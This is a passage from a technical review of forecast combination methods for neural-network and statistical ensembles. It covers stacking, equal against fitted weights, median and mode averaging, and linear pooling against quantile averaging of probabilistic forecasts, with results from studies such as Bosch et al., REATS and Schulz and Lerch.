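Point error here is measured as scaled absolute error, whereas the earlier sections measured gains in squared error. If the distribution of errors keeps the same shape, a 2.5% reduction in absolute error corresponds to about 5% in squared error. Linear stacking's gain on point forecasts is therefore close to what Elliott and Liao considered possible with similar members, even though these members are much more varied. The main difference from the survey results is that the forecasters here had enough data to keep the gain.

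Bosch and colleagues represented each family by the method with the best average rank, and chose the median for simple averages because it ranked above the mean. The median is the harder benchmark because it is less sensitive to a few bad members. In Hasson and colleagues' experiments, the mean had a loss 11% to 23% above the median's. But Bosch and colleagues used the test results to select the best of 18 linear stackers and the best of only two simple averages, which probably overstates the linear stacker's advantage a little. Their results also come from one test period per series and one training run per member.

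Both of the winning linear stackers used the same weights across series and horizons. The best version for quantile forecasts had one weight per member and quantile, and the best version for point forecasts had one weight per member. Even with thousands of series in some datasets, separate weights for each series or horizon did not improve accuracy on average. This fits the estimation-error account well.

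Even with only two validation windows, multi-layer stacking was the best method and linear stacking came second. The nonlinear stacker benefited most from extra windows. Picking a single member worked best with one window, which Bosch and colleagues take as a sign that older data are less informative about the test period.

Multi-layer stacking typically added 12 minutes of computing per dataset to the time spent training the members, compared with 11 seconds for linear stacking and one second for the median. All stackers also require the members' forecasts for every window, and training the 11 members takes about 15 minutes each time. For quantile forecasts, a practitioner would get nearly all of the benefit from linear stacking or greedy selection.

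### Where the gains come from

The gain averaged 5.3% but varied widely between datasets. In Bosch and colleagues' results, linear stacking had a lower quantile loss than the median on 38 datasets and a higher one on 11, with one tie. On a typical dataset, the gain was only about 2.6%. The average is higher because linear stacking lowered the loss by 13% to 32% on 12 datasets.

On all 12, the single member that did best on validation data also beat the median, and on half it beat linear stacking too. The largest gain was for hourly taxi demand, where the median's loss was 48% higher than the best single member's. The median did badly on these datasets because it gave too little influence to one or a few strong members. Many of the datasets come from the papers that introduced Chronos and another foundation model, so Chronos may have seen some of them in training, which would overstate its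 accuracy on new data.

The six-member experiment supports the same conclusion. Removing the five strongest members cut the gain from linear stacking from 5.3% to 2.2% and the gain from greedy selection from 4.8% to 1.0%. The performance-based average was then hardly better than the median. These methods work largely by moving weight from weak members to strong ones, so they help less when the strong ones are gone.

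Multi-layer stacking kept nearly all of its gain, at 5.3% compared with 5.5%. Unlike the simpler methods, it includes six stackers, out of 14, with positive weights that need not sum to one, and three that are nonlinear. These can raise or lower the combined forecast when all the members share a bias, which weights that sum to one cannot do. The nonlinear stacker also did relatively better in this experiment, with the lowest loss on eight datasets instead of four.

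### When flexible stackers lose

Linear stacking lost to the median on three of the seven datasets with fewer than 4,000 validation outcomes, and on eight of the other 43. It lost less often when there were more data, as one would expect, but the numbers are small and there are striking exceptions.

The clearest case is the monthly data from the M4 competition, which has 32,436 series and 2.9 million validation outcomes, more than any other dataset in the study. Linear stacking's loss was 3% above the median's, greedy selection's was 38% above, and the nonlinear stacker's was more than double. Ordinary estimation error can hardly explain bad weights for 11 members when there were 2.9 million outcomes to fit them on. Either the validation windows were a poor guide to the test period, or a few series with extreme losses dominated the results. Multi-layer stacking did best on this dataset, with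 a loss 4% below the median's.

Bosch and colleagues identified 11 datasets on which the stackers differed widely in accuracy and multi-layer stacking tended to underperform. Multi-layer stacking did worse than the median on nine of the 50 datasets. Its loss was 45% higher than the median's on a dataset of only eight electricity load series from a 2017 forecasting competition, and more than twice as high on solar power data.

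The solar data show how this can happen. The dataset has 137 series, but each validation window lasts just 16 hours, because the horizon is 96 ten-minute steps. The window used to weight the stackers therefore covered only half of the times of day in the test period, which matters because solar panels produce nothing at night. The method that keeps the best stacker selected the nonlinear one, which evidently had the lowest loss in that window, but its loss in the test period was almost three times the median's. Bosch and colleagues suggest using more validation data to weight the stackers, which would probably help here.

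Other studies find that stacking can fail on short records. The regression that did badly on Su and colleagues' Walmart data got worse as the pool grew. Its error was 58% above the plain average's with 10 teams and 166% above it with 15. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) reports that stacking can perform poorly on relatively small datasets even when a penalty restrains the weights.

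Nonlinear stackers can still be worthwhile for a particular problem. *Stacking for Probabilistic Short-term Load Forecasting* (2024) combined 16 models' point forecasts of electricity demand into quantile forecasts, in 35 forecasting scenarios. A quantile regression forest, which averages many decision trees, did better than linear quantile regression. The task was different in that study because the members supplied only point forecasts, so the stacker had to learn the spread of the distribution as well as how to combine the forecasts.

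## Whether the ensemble members are interchangeable

On Bosch and colleagues' 50 datasets, stacking gained mainly by moving weight from weak members to strong ones. In a deep ensemble, a forecaster usually cannot tell which members are stronger, because they are copies that differ only in their random starting values. Statisticians call such members exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would change nothing the forecaster knows. Equal weights are then the natural choice, since any others would favour some copies arbitrarily.

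In many pools of neural networks, the members are not interchangeable. They have different designs or training data, and sometimes one has failed.

### The average of similar members

Suppose that M unbiased members have the same error variance σ², and that every pair of errors has the correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix, divided by M². The matrix has M variances equal to σ² and M(M − 1) covariances equal to ρσ², so the result is

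σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the error variance is 1 for a single network, 0.55 for an average of ten and 0.525 for an average of twenty. The first nine added networks therefore reduce the variance by 0.45, and the next ten by only 0.025. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026), which uses the formula to study forecasts of share returns, gives the reduction in variance from adding one member to a pool of M as σ²(1 − ρ)/(M(M + 1)). This is 0.25 for the second network and less than 0.005 for the eleventh.

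Adding more copies cannot reduce the variance below ρσ², which is 0.5 here. This floor comes from errors that the copies share, both unforeseeable shocks and mistakes caused by their common design and data. Averaging also does not remove a shared bias, as *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) points out.

A forecaster can lower the floor on the ensemble's error variance by mixing designs. In simulations, *Diversification Across Predictors* found that a pool of linear models and two kinds of neural network had less correlated errors than pools of a single kind. With ten members, the average has an error variance of 0.82σ² if the correlation is 0.8, and 0.55σ² if it is 0.5. A mixed pool with the lower correlation would therefore have a lower error variance even if its members' error variances were 40% higher. But when the designs differ, the forecaster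 may have good reason to expect one of them to do better than another.

For similar members with unequal weights, *Learning How Much to Think* (2026) derives the more general formula

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ wᵢ²)

When the weights sum to one, the variance is smallest if every weight is 1/M, as Elliott's condition implies. If one of ten copies gets a weight of 0.19 and the others get 0.09 each, the variance rises only from 0.55 to 0.5545.

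Fitting all ten weights by least squares adds more error. With 100 past outcomes, estimation error raises the variance by exactly 9/90, or 10%, from 0.55 to 0.605. A plain average of five copies would have a variance of 0.6, so fitting the weights would cancel the benefit of training the other five.

### Differences too small to fit

The trained copies differ slightly in accuracy, and with enough data a forecaster could identify the better ones. This is rarely worthwhile, because the differences affect only the part of the error that averaging has already made small.

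Suppose the error of each of ten copies has a common part with a variance of 0.5 and an independent part. The independent part has a variance of 0.4 in five of the copies and 0.6 in the other five. The total error variances are 0.9 and 1.1, so the weaker copies are 22% worse. The optimal weights are 0.12 for each of the better copies and 0.08 for each of the others, but they lower the error variance of the combination only from 0.550, with equal weights, to 0.548. By the earlier break-even rule, least squares would need about 2,500 independent outcomes before its fitted weights beat equal weights. A large retailer has that many, but the fitted weights could reduce its error variance by at most 0.4%.

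Studies of neural-network classifiers have had similar results. On one of its datasets, *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found many sets of weights that would have done better than equal weights, but neither of the two weighting methods it tried did significantly better. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) concludes that equal weights can be expected to perform about as well as Bayesian methods, which weight each network by its probability given the training data.

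However, the same paper reports that weights optimised on additional data can improve on equal weights when they account for how often pairs of networks err together. It also reports that a plain average of many models from the same training run can do worse than a more careful weighting. These models are not exchangeable in the way separately trained copies are, because a forecaster knows which came early in training and which came late.

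### Equal treatment without the arithmetic mean

If members are interchangeable, the combined forecast should not depend on which member made which forecast. The arithmetic mean meets this requirement, but so do the median, the mode and a trimmed mean. They differ in how they respond to extreme forecasts, which matters because training sometimes goes wrong and produces a member that makes them.

Suppose five copies of a network forecast electricity demand of 99, 100, 101, 103 and 160 megawatts, and demand turns out to be 102. The last copy's training evidently failed. The mean, 112.6, misses by 10.6, while the median, 101, misses by 1. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts and averaging the other three gives 101.3. All three methods treat the copies alike, since none uses information about which copy made which forecast.

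Training more copies reduces the effect of any single failure on the mean, but it also gives more chances for training to fail. If one run in twenty fails and forecasts 60 megawatts too high, the mean will be about 3 megawatts too high however many copies there are, but the median will hardly change.

When every run succeeds, the median is less accurate than the mean, but only slightly in a deep ensemble. For normally distributed noise and a large pool, the members' independent noise adds about 57% more variance to the median than to the mean. With twenty members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, this raises the total error variance by less than 3%.

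*Neural network ensemble operators for time series forecasting* (Kourentzes, Barrow and Crone, 2014) was an early large-scale test of these alternatives. It compared the unweighted mean, median and mode of forecasts from between 10 and 100 networks for each of 3,443 monthly series, of which 3,000 were US economic series and 443 were UK retail sales. It estimated the mode by placing a small bell curve over each forecast, adding the curves and taking the forecast value at which their sum was highest.

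The table gives the average error for networks trained from different random starts. The measure is absolute error divided by the average fitting-period error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value.

| Series and number of networks | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economic, 10 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| US economic, 30 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| US economic, 100 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
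| UK retail, 10 | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| UK retail, 30 | 1.31 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| UK retail, 100 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.12 |

The mean was the weakest method in every pool of 30 or more networks. The mode needed about 30 forecasts to work well, because with 10 the sum of the bell curves gives a poor estimate of where the forecasts cluster. Across all pool sizes, the mode was significantly better than the median, and the median significantly better than the mean. On the retail data, exponential smoothing, a simple statistical method, had an average error of 1.12, lower than that of the mean of 100 networks.

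Much of the difference between the mean and the mode came from a minority of difficult series. With 100 networks, the mean's average error on the US data was 15% higher than the mode's, but its median error was only 5% higher (0.64 compared with 0.61). Kourentzes and colleagues also saw little sign that the mean had stopped improving at 100 networks, as one would expect if adding networks was still diluting extreme forecasts.

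These results are now mainly of historical interest. Each network was trained on a single series, some with only about 75 months of data, and such networks probably fail more often than current ones trained on thousands of series. Bosch and colleagues still found that the median was a better simple average than the mean in their much more modern pool.

### Networks trained for different kinds of data

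Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, deliberately made the members of their portfolios different. They pretrained small networks of the Chronos-Bolt design (1 to 9 million parameters) on a large collection of time series, then made specialists by briefly training copies of these "generalists" on parts of the collection. One portfolio had specialists in five sampling frequencies, such as hourly and weekly, and another had specialists in six domains, such as energy and retail. Each also included a generalist.

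For a new dataset, the researchers set the weights by greedy selection on the most recent part of its history. Replacing greedy selection with a simple average raised the error by 0.242 for point forecasts and 0.180 for probabilistic ones, on a scale where a forecast that repeats the previous season scores 1. Weighting each member by its performance was only somewhat better than the simple average, raising the error by 0.186 and 0.142 relative to greedy selection.

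Equal weights did badly because most of the specialists were unsuited to any given task. An hourly specialist and a weekly specialist might be equally accurate across all datasets, but a forecaster with hourly data knows to prefer the hourly specialist before seeing any forecast errors. Greedy selection tended to favour specialists that matched the frequency or domain of the data, and it kept only about 2.5 networks on average from portfolios of six or seven. Using only the network with the best validation performance was nearly as accurate. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out unsuitable members, and finely tuned weights added little.

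Kayaalp and colleagues also pooled generalists trained on the same data from different random starts. They concluded that this brought no significant gain over a single generalist, which they attributed to bias outweighing variance in pretrained networks. To check this explanation, they trained ten generalists of each size and tested them on 10,000 noise-free artificial series. The bias column below is the squared error of the ten networks' average forecast, and the variance column is their average squared distance from it. The last two columns give the reduction in error on the real benchmark data from pooling generalists.

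| Parameters | Bias | Variance | Variance as share of total | Gain in quantile loss | Gain in point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 65.3 | 10.1 | 13% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 2 million | 49.0 | 12.3 | 20% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 4 million | 22.0 | 6.4 | 23% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 9 million | 20.1 | 8.4 | 29% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

Bias is larger than variance at every size, but the variance is still substantial. By the identity for squared error, a typical 9-million-parameter network had a squared error of 28.5, of which 20.1 came from bias and 8.4 from variance. The plain average of the ten networks had a squared error of 20.1, so averaging removed 29% of the error. The share was larger for the bigger networks because bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

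The gains on real data are smaller, partly because real series contain shocks that no network can forecast, and partly because the table does not measure the gains in squared error. But they are not trivial compared with the specialists' gains. At the largest size, pooled generalists had a quantile loss of 0.919 relative to a single network of the smallest size. The domain specialists were only slightly better at 0.915, but the frequency specialists were clearly better at 0.896.

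The gains in the table also come from greedy selection, so they do not show how well a plain average of the generalists would have done. When the members are exchangeable, greedy selection has little basis for choosing among them, and it may discard some that would have reduced the variance. A plain average of the generalists might therefore have gained more than greedy selection did, even though equal weights were a poor choice for the specialists.

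### Foundation models of unequal accuracy

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REATS*, tested several ways of weighting existing networks on eight standard datasets. Their first pool contained four time-series foundation models: MOIRAI, MOMENT, TimeMoE and TimesFM. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, and the researchers averaged the mean squared errors over the datasets.

Equal weights scored 0.1902. Fixed weights, which were non-negative and fitted to each dataset's validation data, scored 0.1597. The paper's proposed method, also called REATS, scored 0.1384 by setting new weights for every input.

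REATS uses a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to choose the weights. The model receives a written summary of features of the recent data, such as trend, seasonality and noise, descriptions of the members, and the best weights for three similar stretches of training data. It then writes a short explanation and a percentage for each member. The researchers first trained it to imitate weights that were best in hindsight, then rewarded it for weights that gave a low forecast error.

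The results for each dataset show where the gains came from. The four transformer datasets record the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers in two counties. The last column gives REATS's results after its first stage of training, when its average score was 0.1455.

| Dataset | Best member | Worst member | Equal weights | Fixed fitted weights | Weights set per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
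| Weather | 0.0039 | 0.5683 | 0.0766 | 0.0069 | 0.0050 |
| Traffic | 0.0831 | 0.9884 | 0.1508 | 0.0823 | 0.0806 |
| Transformers, county 2, 15-minute | 0.1416 | 0.3164 | 0.1771 | 0.1429 | 0.1381 |
| Electricity | 0.3902 | 0.7635 | 0.4593 | 0.3930 | 0.3839 |
| Exchange rates | 0.1675 | 0.3037 | 0.1932 | 0.1967 | 0.1466 |
| Transformers, county 2, hourly | 0.1996 | 0.2765 | 0.2077 | 0.2013 | 0.1864 |
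| Transformers, county 1, 15-minute | 0.0997 | 0.1273 | 0.0944 | 0.0928 | 0.0831 |
| Transformers, county 1, hourly | 0.1712 | 0.2161 | 0.1624 | 0.1618 | 0.1403 |

The weather, traffic and electricity datasets account for 84% of the gap between equal and fixed fitted weights. MOMENT was the worst member on all three, and its error on the weather data was more than 100 times that of TimesFM. On these datasets the fitted weights did about as well as the best single member, so they mostly avoided the poor members. In the last two rows, where the worst member's error was less than 30% above the best member's, fitting the weights reduced the error by less than 2%.

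On exchange rates, equal weights had an error of 0.1932, compared with 0.1967 for weights fitted to validation data. This dataset had the smallest validation set, with 665 forecasts made on successive days. Each forecast covers 96 days, so they overlap heavily, and the validation period has room for only about eight non-overlapping forecasts. Weights fitted to the much longer training period did better than either, with an error of 0.1703.

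On the hourly data from county 1, fixed weights improved on equal weights by only 0.4%, but REATS, which sets the weights for each input, improved on them by 14%. Members can evidently have similar accuracy over a whole dataset while each does better on some kinds of input than on others. But learning to recognise those inputs is hard. A smaller neural network that also set weights for each input averaged 0.1602, no better than fixed weights. Five general-purpose language models without the special training scored between 0.1594 and 0.1753.

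### A pool with a failed member

Zhang and colleagues' second pool contained four smaller networks they trained for each dataset: CARD, LSINet, PDF and TimeXer. TimeXer's average error was 1.6664. Its error on the transformer data was roughly ten or more times the next-worst member's, which looks more like a failed run than a weak design. LSINet and PDF also failed on the traffic data and did badly on the weather data.

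Equal weights scored 0.3173 on average, much worse than the best single member, CARD, at 0.2111. With four members, a failed one contributes a quarter of its error to the average, and so about a sixteenth of its squared error. On the hourly data from county 1, TimeXer's mean squared error was 1.91, a sixteenth of which is 0.12. The other three members had errors around 0.16. Equal weights scored 0.242 on this dataset, compared with 0.155 for fixed weights fitted to the training data.

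A forecaster didn't need precise weights to avoid most of this damage. Calculating the inverse-error weights that Smith and Wallis recommended from the training data lowered the average score from 0.3173 to 0.1420. The full fit to the same data reached 0.1352, so the simpler rule achieved 96% of the improvement. The researchers did not test the median, which might have limited TimeXer's effect without any fitting, but would have helped less on the traffic data, where three of the four members failed.

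REATS lowered the average further, to 0.1080, but 86% of that improvement came from the weather data. On the other seven datasets together, its error was only 3.5% below the fixed weights' error. General-purpose language models did worse than the fixed weights in this pool, with scores from 0.1709 to 0.2210.

### Pools of similar accuracy

Equal weights look much better when every member is a reasonable forecaster. In *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025) benchmarked foundation models against an equal-weight average of four established statistical methods (ARIMA, Theta and two kinds of exponential smoothing). The test covered more than 100,000 series from 15 forecasting competition datasets.

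For point forecasts, the four-method average had a lower error than ARIMA alone on 12 of the 15 datasets. On quarterly tourism data, its scaled error was 0.539 compared with ARIMA's 0.727. The average needed no validation data and was unlikely to perform badly, since all four methods have long worked well on this kind of series.

Olivares and colleagues conclude that statistical methods and their combinations consistently beat foundation models, but their results for point forecasts are more mixed. PatchTST, one of the networks they pretrained without the competition data, had a lower error than the four-method average on 10 of the 15 datasets. They did not try fitted weights, so the study supports the equal-weight average as a strong benchmark but does not show whether a weighted average would do better.

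Domagk, Feistel and colleagues (2026) compared weighting methods in *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters*. They forecast, one year ahead, 716 weekly measures of power quality, such as voltage distortion, on the German and Estonian transmission networks. They tried all 247 possible ensembles of two or more of their eight statistical models. They combined the forecasts in each ensemble by mean, by median, with weights based on the models' average errors, and with weights based on their average ranks.

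The median of four models gave the best result, with an average percentage error of 17.68%. For the same four models, the rank-based weights had an error of 17.74% and the error-based weights 17.77%, even though the researchers calculated both sets of weights with hindsight, from the models' performance in the test period.

The error-based weights had little chance of making a difference because they were almost equal. The four models had average errors between 18.22% and 20.88%, so weights in inverse proportion to error come to about 0.26, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.23, compared with 0.25 each under equal weighting. The comparison is weak evidence about optimal weights, which would also depend on how the models' errors are correlated.

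Which models went into the ensemble mattered more than how Domagk and colleagues combined them. The hundredth-best of the 988 combinations scored 18.19%, barely ahead of the best single model's 18.22%, so most of the combinations probably did worse than that model. The successful ones drew mainly on the five most accurate models, in groups of four or five. A forecaster would have had to identify those five in advance, but the researchers identified them from the same year of data they used to score the ensembles.

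## How to average probabilistic forecasts from neural networks

Domagk and colleagues combined point forecasts, for which equal weights and the arithmetic mean fully specify the combination. But many neural networks forecast a whole distribution, so even with equal weights, a forecaster must choose between averaging the members' probabilities and averaging their quantiles. The results can differ a great deal.

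### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Suppose two networks forecast the speed of a wind gust in metres per second. Both forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, but one has a mean of 7 and the other a mean of 10.

The linear pool averages probabilities. If Fᵢ(z) is the probability that member i gives to an outcome of z or less, the pool of m members is

F(z) = (1/m) Σᵢ Fᵢ(z)

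For a gust of 8 or less, the two networks give probabilities of 84% and 2%, so the pool gives 43%.

Quantile averaging fixes the probability and averages the speeds. If Qᵢ(p) is member i's quantile at level p, the combined quantile is

Q(p) = (1/m) Σᵢ Qᵢ(p)

The networks' 90% quantiles are 8.28 and 11.28, so the combined 90% quantile is 9.78.

| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5 | 8.5 |
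| Variance | 3.25 | 1 |
| Central 90% range | 5.7 to 11.3 | 6.9 to 10.1 |
| Shape | Two peaks, near 7 and 10 | Normal |

The pool's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, which is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 here. Quantile averaging gives a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the members'. The difference between the members' means, 7 and 10, therefore widens the pool but not the quantile average.

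Quantile averaging keeps the members' shape when they differ only in location and scale, as normal distributions do. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor et al.) points out that this can be good or bad. If outcomes are normal, the combined forecast should be normal too. But if the members assume normality only for convenience, the combined forecast will still be normal even when outcomes are not.

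Under both rules, as with point forecasts, the combined forecast scores no worse than its members do on average. The CRPS can also be written as the squared difference between F(z) and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, integrated over z. The identity for squared error applies at every z, so the pool's CRPS equals the members' average CRPS minus a term for the spread of their probabilities. Quantile averaging also does no worse than the members' average CRPS, because the quantile loss of an average quantile is never more than the average of the members' quantile losses.

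The table gives the CRPS in the wind example for two possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Average of the two members | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.994 | 0.522 | 0.234 |
| 7 or 10 | 1.335 | 0.863 | 0.994 |

The pool gains 0.472 over the average member in both rows, because its gain depends only on the forecasts. Quantile averaging gains more than the pool when the outcome falls between the two means, within about 1.2 of 8.5, and less when one of the networks was right. The better rule therefore depends on whether outcomes tend to fall between the members' forecasts or close to one of them.

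### Why pooling makes calibrated forecasts too wide

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proved that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated. The proof uses the probability integral transform, the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. For example, if a forecast's 90% quantile was 120 megawatts and demand was 120 megawatts, the transform is 0.9.

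A probability integral transform (PIT) value is the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed outcome. For a calibrated forecaster, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many occasions, so their variance is 1/12. The variance is higher when the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails, and lower when they are too wide, because the outcomes cluster near the middle.

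The pool's probability integral transform is the average of the members' transforms, since F(y) is the average of the Fᵢ(y). Averaging quantities with the same variance lowers the variance unless they are perfectly correlated. If two calibrated members have transforms with a correlation of 0.8, the pool's transform has a variance of 0.9/12, below the 1/12 of a calibrated forecast, so the pool's forecasts are too wide. Averaging reduces the error of point forecasts for the same reason.

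The proof holds for any positive weights that sum to one, so fitting the weights doesn't solve the problem. Gneiting and Ranjan also showed that the pool is always at least as wide, relative to the outcomes, as its narrowest member. If all the members are too wide, no choice of weights can correct the pool.

If a pooled distribution is too wide, a forecaster can narrow it by transforming its probabilities. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* uses the beta-transformed pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting proposed in 2010. It passes each pooled probability through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, with two parameters fitted to past data. The probabilities stay the same when both parameters are 1. When both are 2, a pooled probability x becomes 3x² − 2x³, so 10% becomes 2.8% and 90% becomes 97.2%, which makes the distribution narrower.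 Wang and colleagues also describe a spread-adjusted pool, which rescales the members' distributions by a common factor before pooling them.

The problem also affects forecasts of yes-or-no events, where quantile averaging doesn't help because the outcome can only be 0 or 1. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two forecasters each reach 80% from independent evidence. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, but the linear pool stays at 80%. The beta transform with both parameters at 2 would raise the pooled forecast to 90%. If the forecasters are two copies of one network that used the same evidence, 80% may be about right.

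### Matching the width to the errors

Quantile averaging can also make forecasts too wide. For normal forecasts with equal variances, the identity for squared error shows by how much. Let σ² be the average squared error of the members' means and D the average variance of those means around their average. Both rules give the combined forecast the same mean, whose mean squared error is σ² − D.

If each member forecasts a variance of s², quantile averaging gives a variance of s² and the pool gives s² + D on average. When the members are calibrated, s² equals σ², so quantile averaging overstates the variance by D and the pool overstates it by 2D.

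In the earlier example, two members each see only one of the two variables behind the outcome. Each member has a mean squared error of 2, their average has an error of 1.5, and D is 0.5. The table compares the results when the members' own forecasts are calibrated and when they are too narrow.

| Variance each member forecasts | Variance under linear pool | Variance under quantile averaging | Actual mean squared error of the average |
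|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (calibrated) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Quantile averaging gives the right variance when the members are slightly overconfident, and the pool does when they are more overconfident. The two variances are equally far off when s² is σ² − 1.5D, which is 1.25 in this example. This comparison covers only the variance, and the shape of the distribution can matter too.

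The choice between pooling and quantile averaging matters less when the members are similar. If ten copies of a network each have a mean squared error of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, then D, the variance of their predictions around the ensemble mean, is only 0.09. Pooling calibrated copies would then give a standard deviation about 4% larger than quantile averaging would.

### Evidence from surveys and expert panels

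*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) proves that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, but that the quantile average has the lower variance. It also compares them on probability forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better both when the probability average, or linear pool, was too wide and when it was too narrow.

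Surprisingly, the narrower forecast won even though the pool was already too narrow. Lichtendahl and colleagues say such a gain is possible because of the quantile average's shape. In the wind example, the pool's density at 8.5 is 0.13, lower than at 7 or 10, even though 8.5 is the best single guess. The quantile average's density peaks there, at 0.40.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from 49 studies in which experts gave quantiles for uncertain quantities. In 28 of the studies, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that the quantile average was accurate. The test rejected the same hypothesis for combinations weighted by the experts' performance in only three. Quantile averages were on average the narrowest, and so the most informative, forecasts, but their accuracy suffered.

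These results fit the calculation above if the experts were overconfident and disagreed widely, because disagreement widens a pool but not a quantile average. The comparison also favours fitted weights, but the test measures only calibration. A very wide forecast can pass it without being useful, so the result doesn't show which method would have had the better CRPS.

### Three kinds of neural network

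Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, compared the rules on copies of neural networks that differed only in their random starts. They had no reason to expect one copy to be better than another, so they gave all copies equal weights throughout. They used three kinds of network:

- a distributional regression network, whose outputs are the location and scale of a standard distribution such as the normal
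- a Bernstein quantile network, whose outputs are the coefficients of a polynomial that gives the quantile at every level
- a histogram network, whose outputs are the probabilities that the outcome falls in each of a fixed set of bins

Many practitioners average the outputs of a network's trained copies. This is quantile averaging if the outputs are the means and standard deviations of normal forecasts or the coefficients of polynomial quantile functions, and linear pooling if they are bin probabilities. A practitioner who changes the output layer can therefore change the combination rule without noticing.

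In the first simulation, the outcome was a linear function of five variables plus normal noise whose size also depended on those variables. Schulz and Lerch trained 40 networks of each kind on 6,000 cases, tested them on 10,000 and repeated the procedure 50 times. They measured a combination's skill as the share of the gap it closed between the average network's CRPS and the best possible CRPS.

For the networks with normal output, quantile averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap, and pooling at most 2.5%. These networks were already well calibrated, and pooling widened their forecasts. Results for the polynomial networks were similar, but the difference between the two methods was smaller. Pooling them brought the coverage of the roughly 90% intervals closest to the intended level, but its CRPS was still worse, so coverage at one level is evidently a poor guide to the rest of the distribution.

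The second simulation had a nonlinear pattern and skewed noise. In this simulation, the linear pool beat quantile averaging for the networks with normal output, even though the linear pool's forecasts were the widest and its coverage was furthest from the intended level. Schulz and Lerch left the networks untuned in both simulations to include badly calibrated members.

One likely reason is that the true distribution was skewed, while a quantile average of normal forecasts is always normal. A mixture of normal distributions with different means and variances can be skewed or have heavier tails. Each polynomial network could already represent a skewed distribution, and with these networks all the rules performed about equally well, closing up to 16% of the gap.

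The researchers then used real forecasts of wind gusts in Germany. The German weather service runs a physical model of the atmosphere 20 times with slightly different settings, and the networks learn to correct the results. The data cover 175 weather stations from late 2010 to 2016. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (Schulz and Lerch, 2021) had already used them to compare correction methods. To compare combination rules, the researchers trained 100 networks of each kind for each of four forecast horizons up to 18 hours. From each set of 100, they drew random ensembles of 2 to 40 networks, with 20 draws for each size.

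For the normal-type and polynomial networks, the linear pool lowered the CRPS by up to 1.6% compared with the average network, and quantile averaging did better. (The normal-type networks used a logistic distribution cut off at zero, since wind speeds cannot be negative.) These percentages are not comparable with those from the simulations because the best possible CRPS is unknown for real weather. Schulz and Lerch instead measured the gap from zero, a score no forecaster could reach.

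Most of the benefit came from the first 10 networks, and those beyond the 20th added little, as the formula for the average of similar members predicts.

### A common shift and a common scale

Schulz and Lerch also tested whether fitting a correction to the combined forecast would help. Writing Q̄(p) for the plain quantile average, the corrected forecast is

Q(p) = a + c × Q̄(p)

The shift a moves the whole distribution, and the scale c stretches or shrinks it. Both were chosen by minimising the CRPS on validation data, and each was also fitted alone. Every network gets the same weight, c/m, so the method doesn't require judging which networks are better. It has at most two parameters to estimate, however many networks there are.

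Scaling a forecast changes its location as well as its width. In the wind example, a scale of 1.1 turns the normal forecast with mean 8.5 and standard deviation 1 into one with mean 9.35 and standard deviation 1.1. A shift of −0.85 moves the mean back to 8.5, but the same scale and shift apply to every forecast, so a mean of 20 would become 21.15. Correcting the width can therefore make the location worse for some forecasts.

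The table shows which methods had the best CRPS in each test.

| Test | Normal or logistic output | Polynomial output | Histogram output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with normal noise | Plain quantile averaging | Plain quantile averaging | Quantile averaging with shift and scale |
| Simulation with skewed noise | Linear pool | All about equal | Quantile averaging, with or without correction |
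| Wind gusts | Quantile averaging with shift, with or without scale | Quantile averaging with shift, with or without scale | Quantile averaging with shift and scale |

The correction helped most with the histogram networks in the first simulation. Their 90% intervals were more than twice as long as those of the best possible forecast, and neither the pool nor plain quantile averaging could correct this. A fitted scale below 1 made the forecasts well calibrated, although they were still less accurate than those of the other networks.

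When the members were already calibrated, estimating the shift and scale only added error. In a few runs with normal output, the corrected forecast was worse than the average network. Estimating member weights involves the same trade-off, but the shift and scale are fewer quantities to estimate, and correcting them often improves the forecast more because copies of a network tend to share the same bias and the same error in width.

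In the skewed simulation, the histogram forecasts were again much too wide, but applying a common scale did not help, because shifting and stretching a distribution cannot correct its shape.

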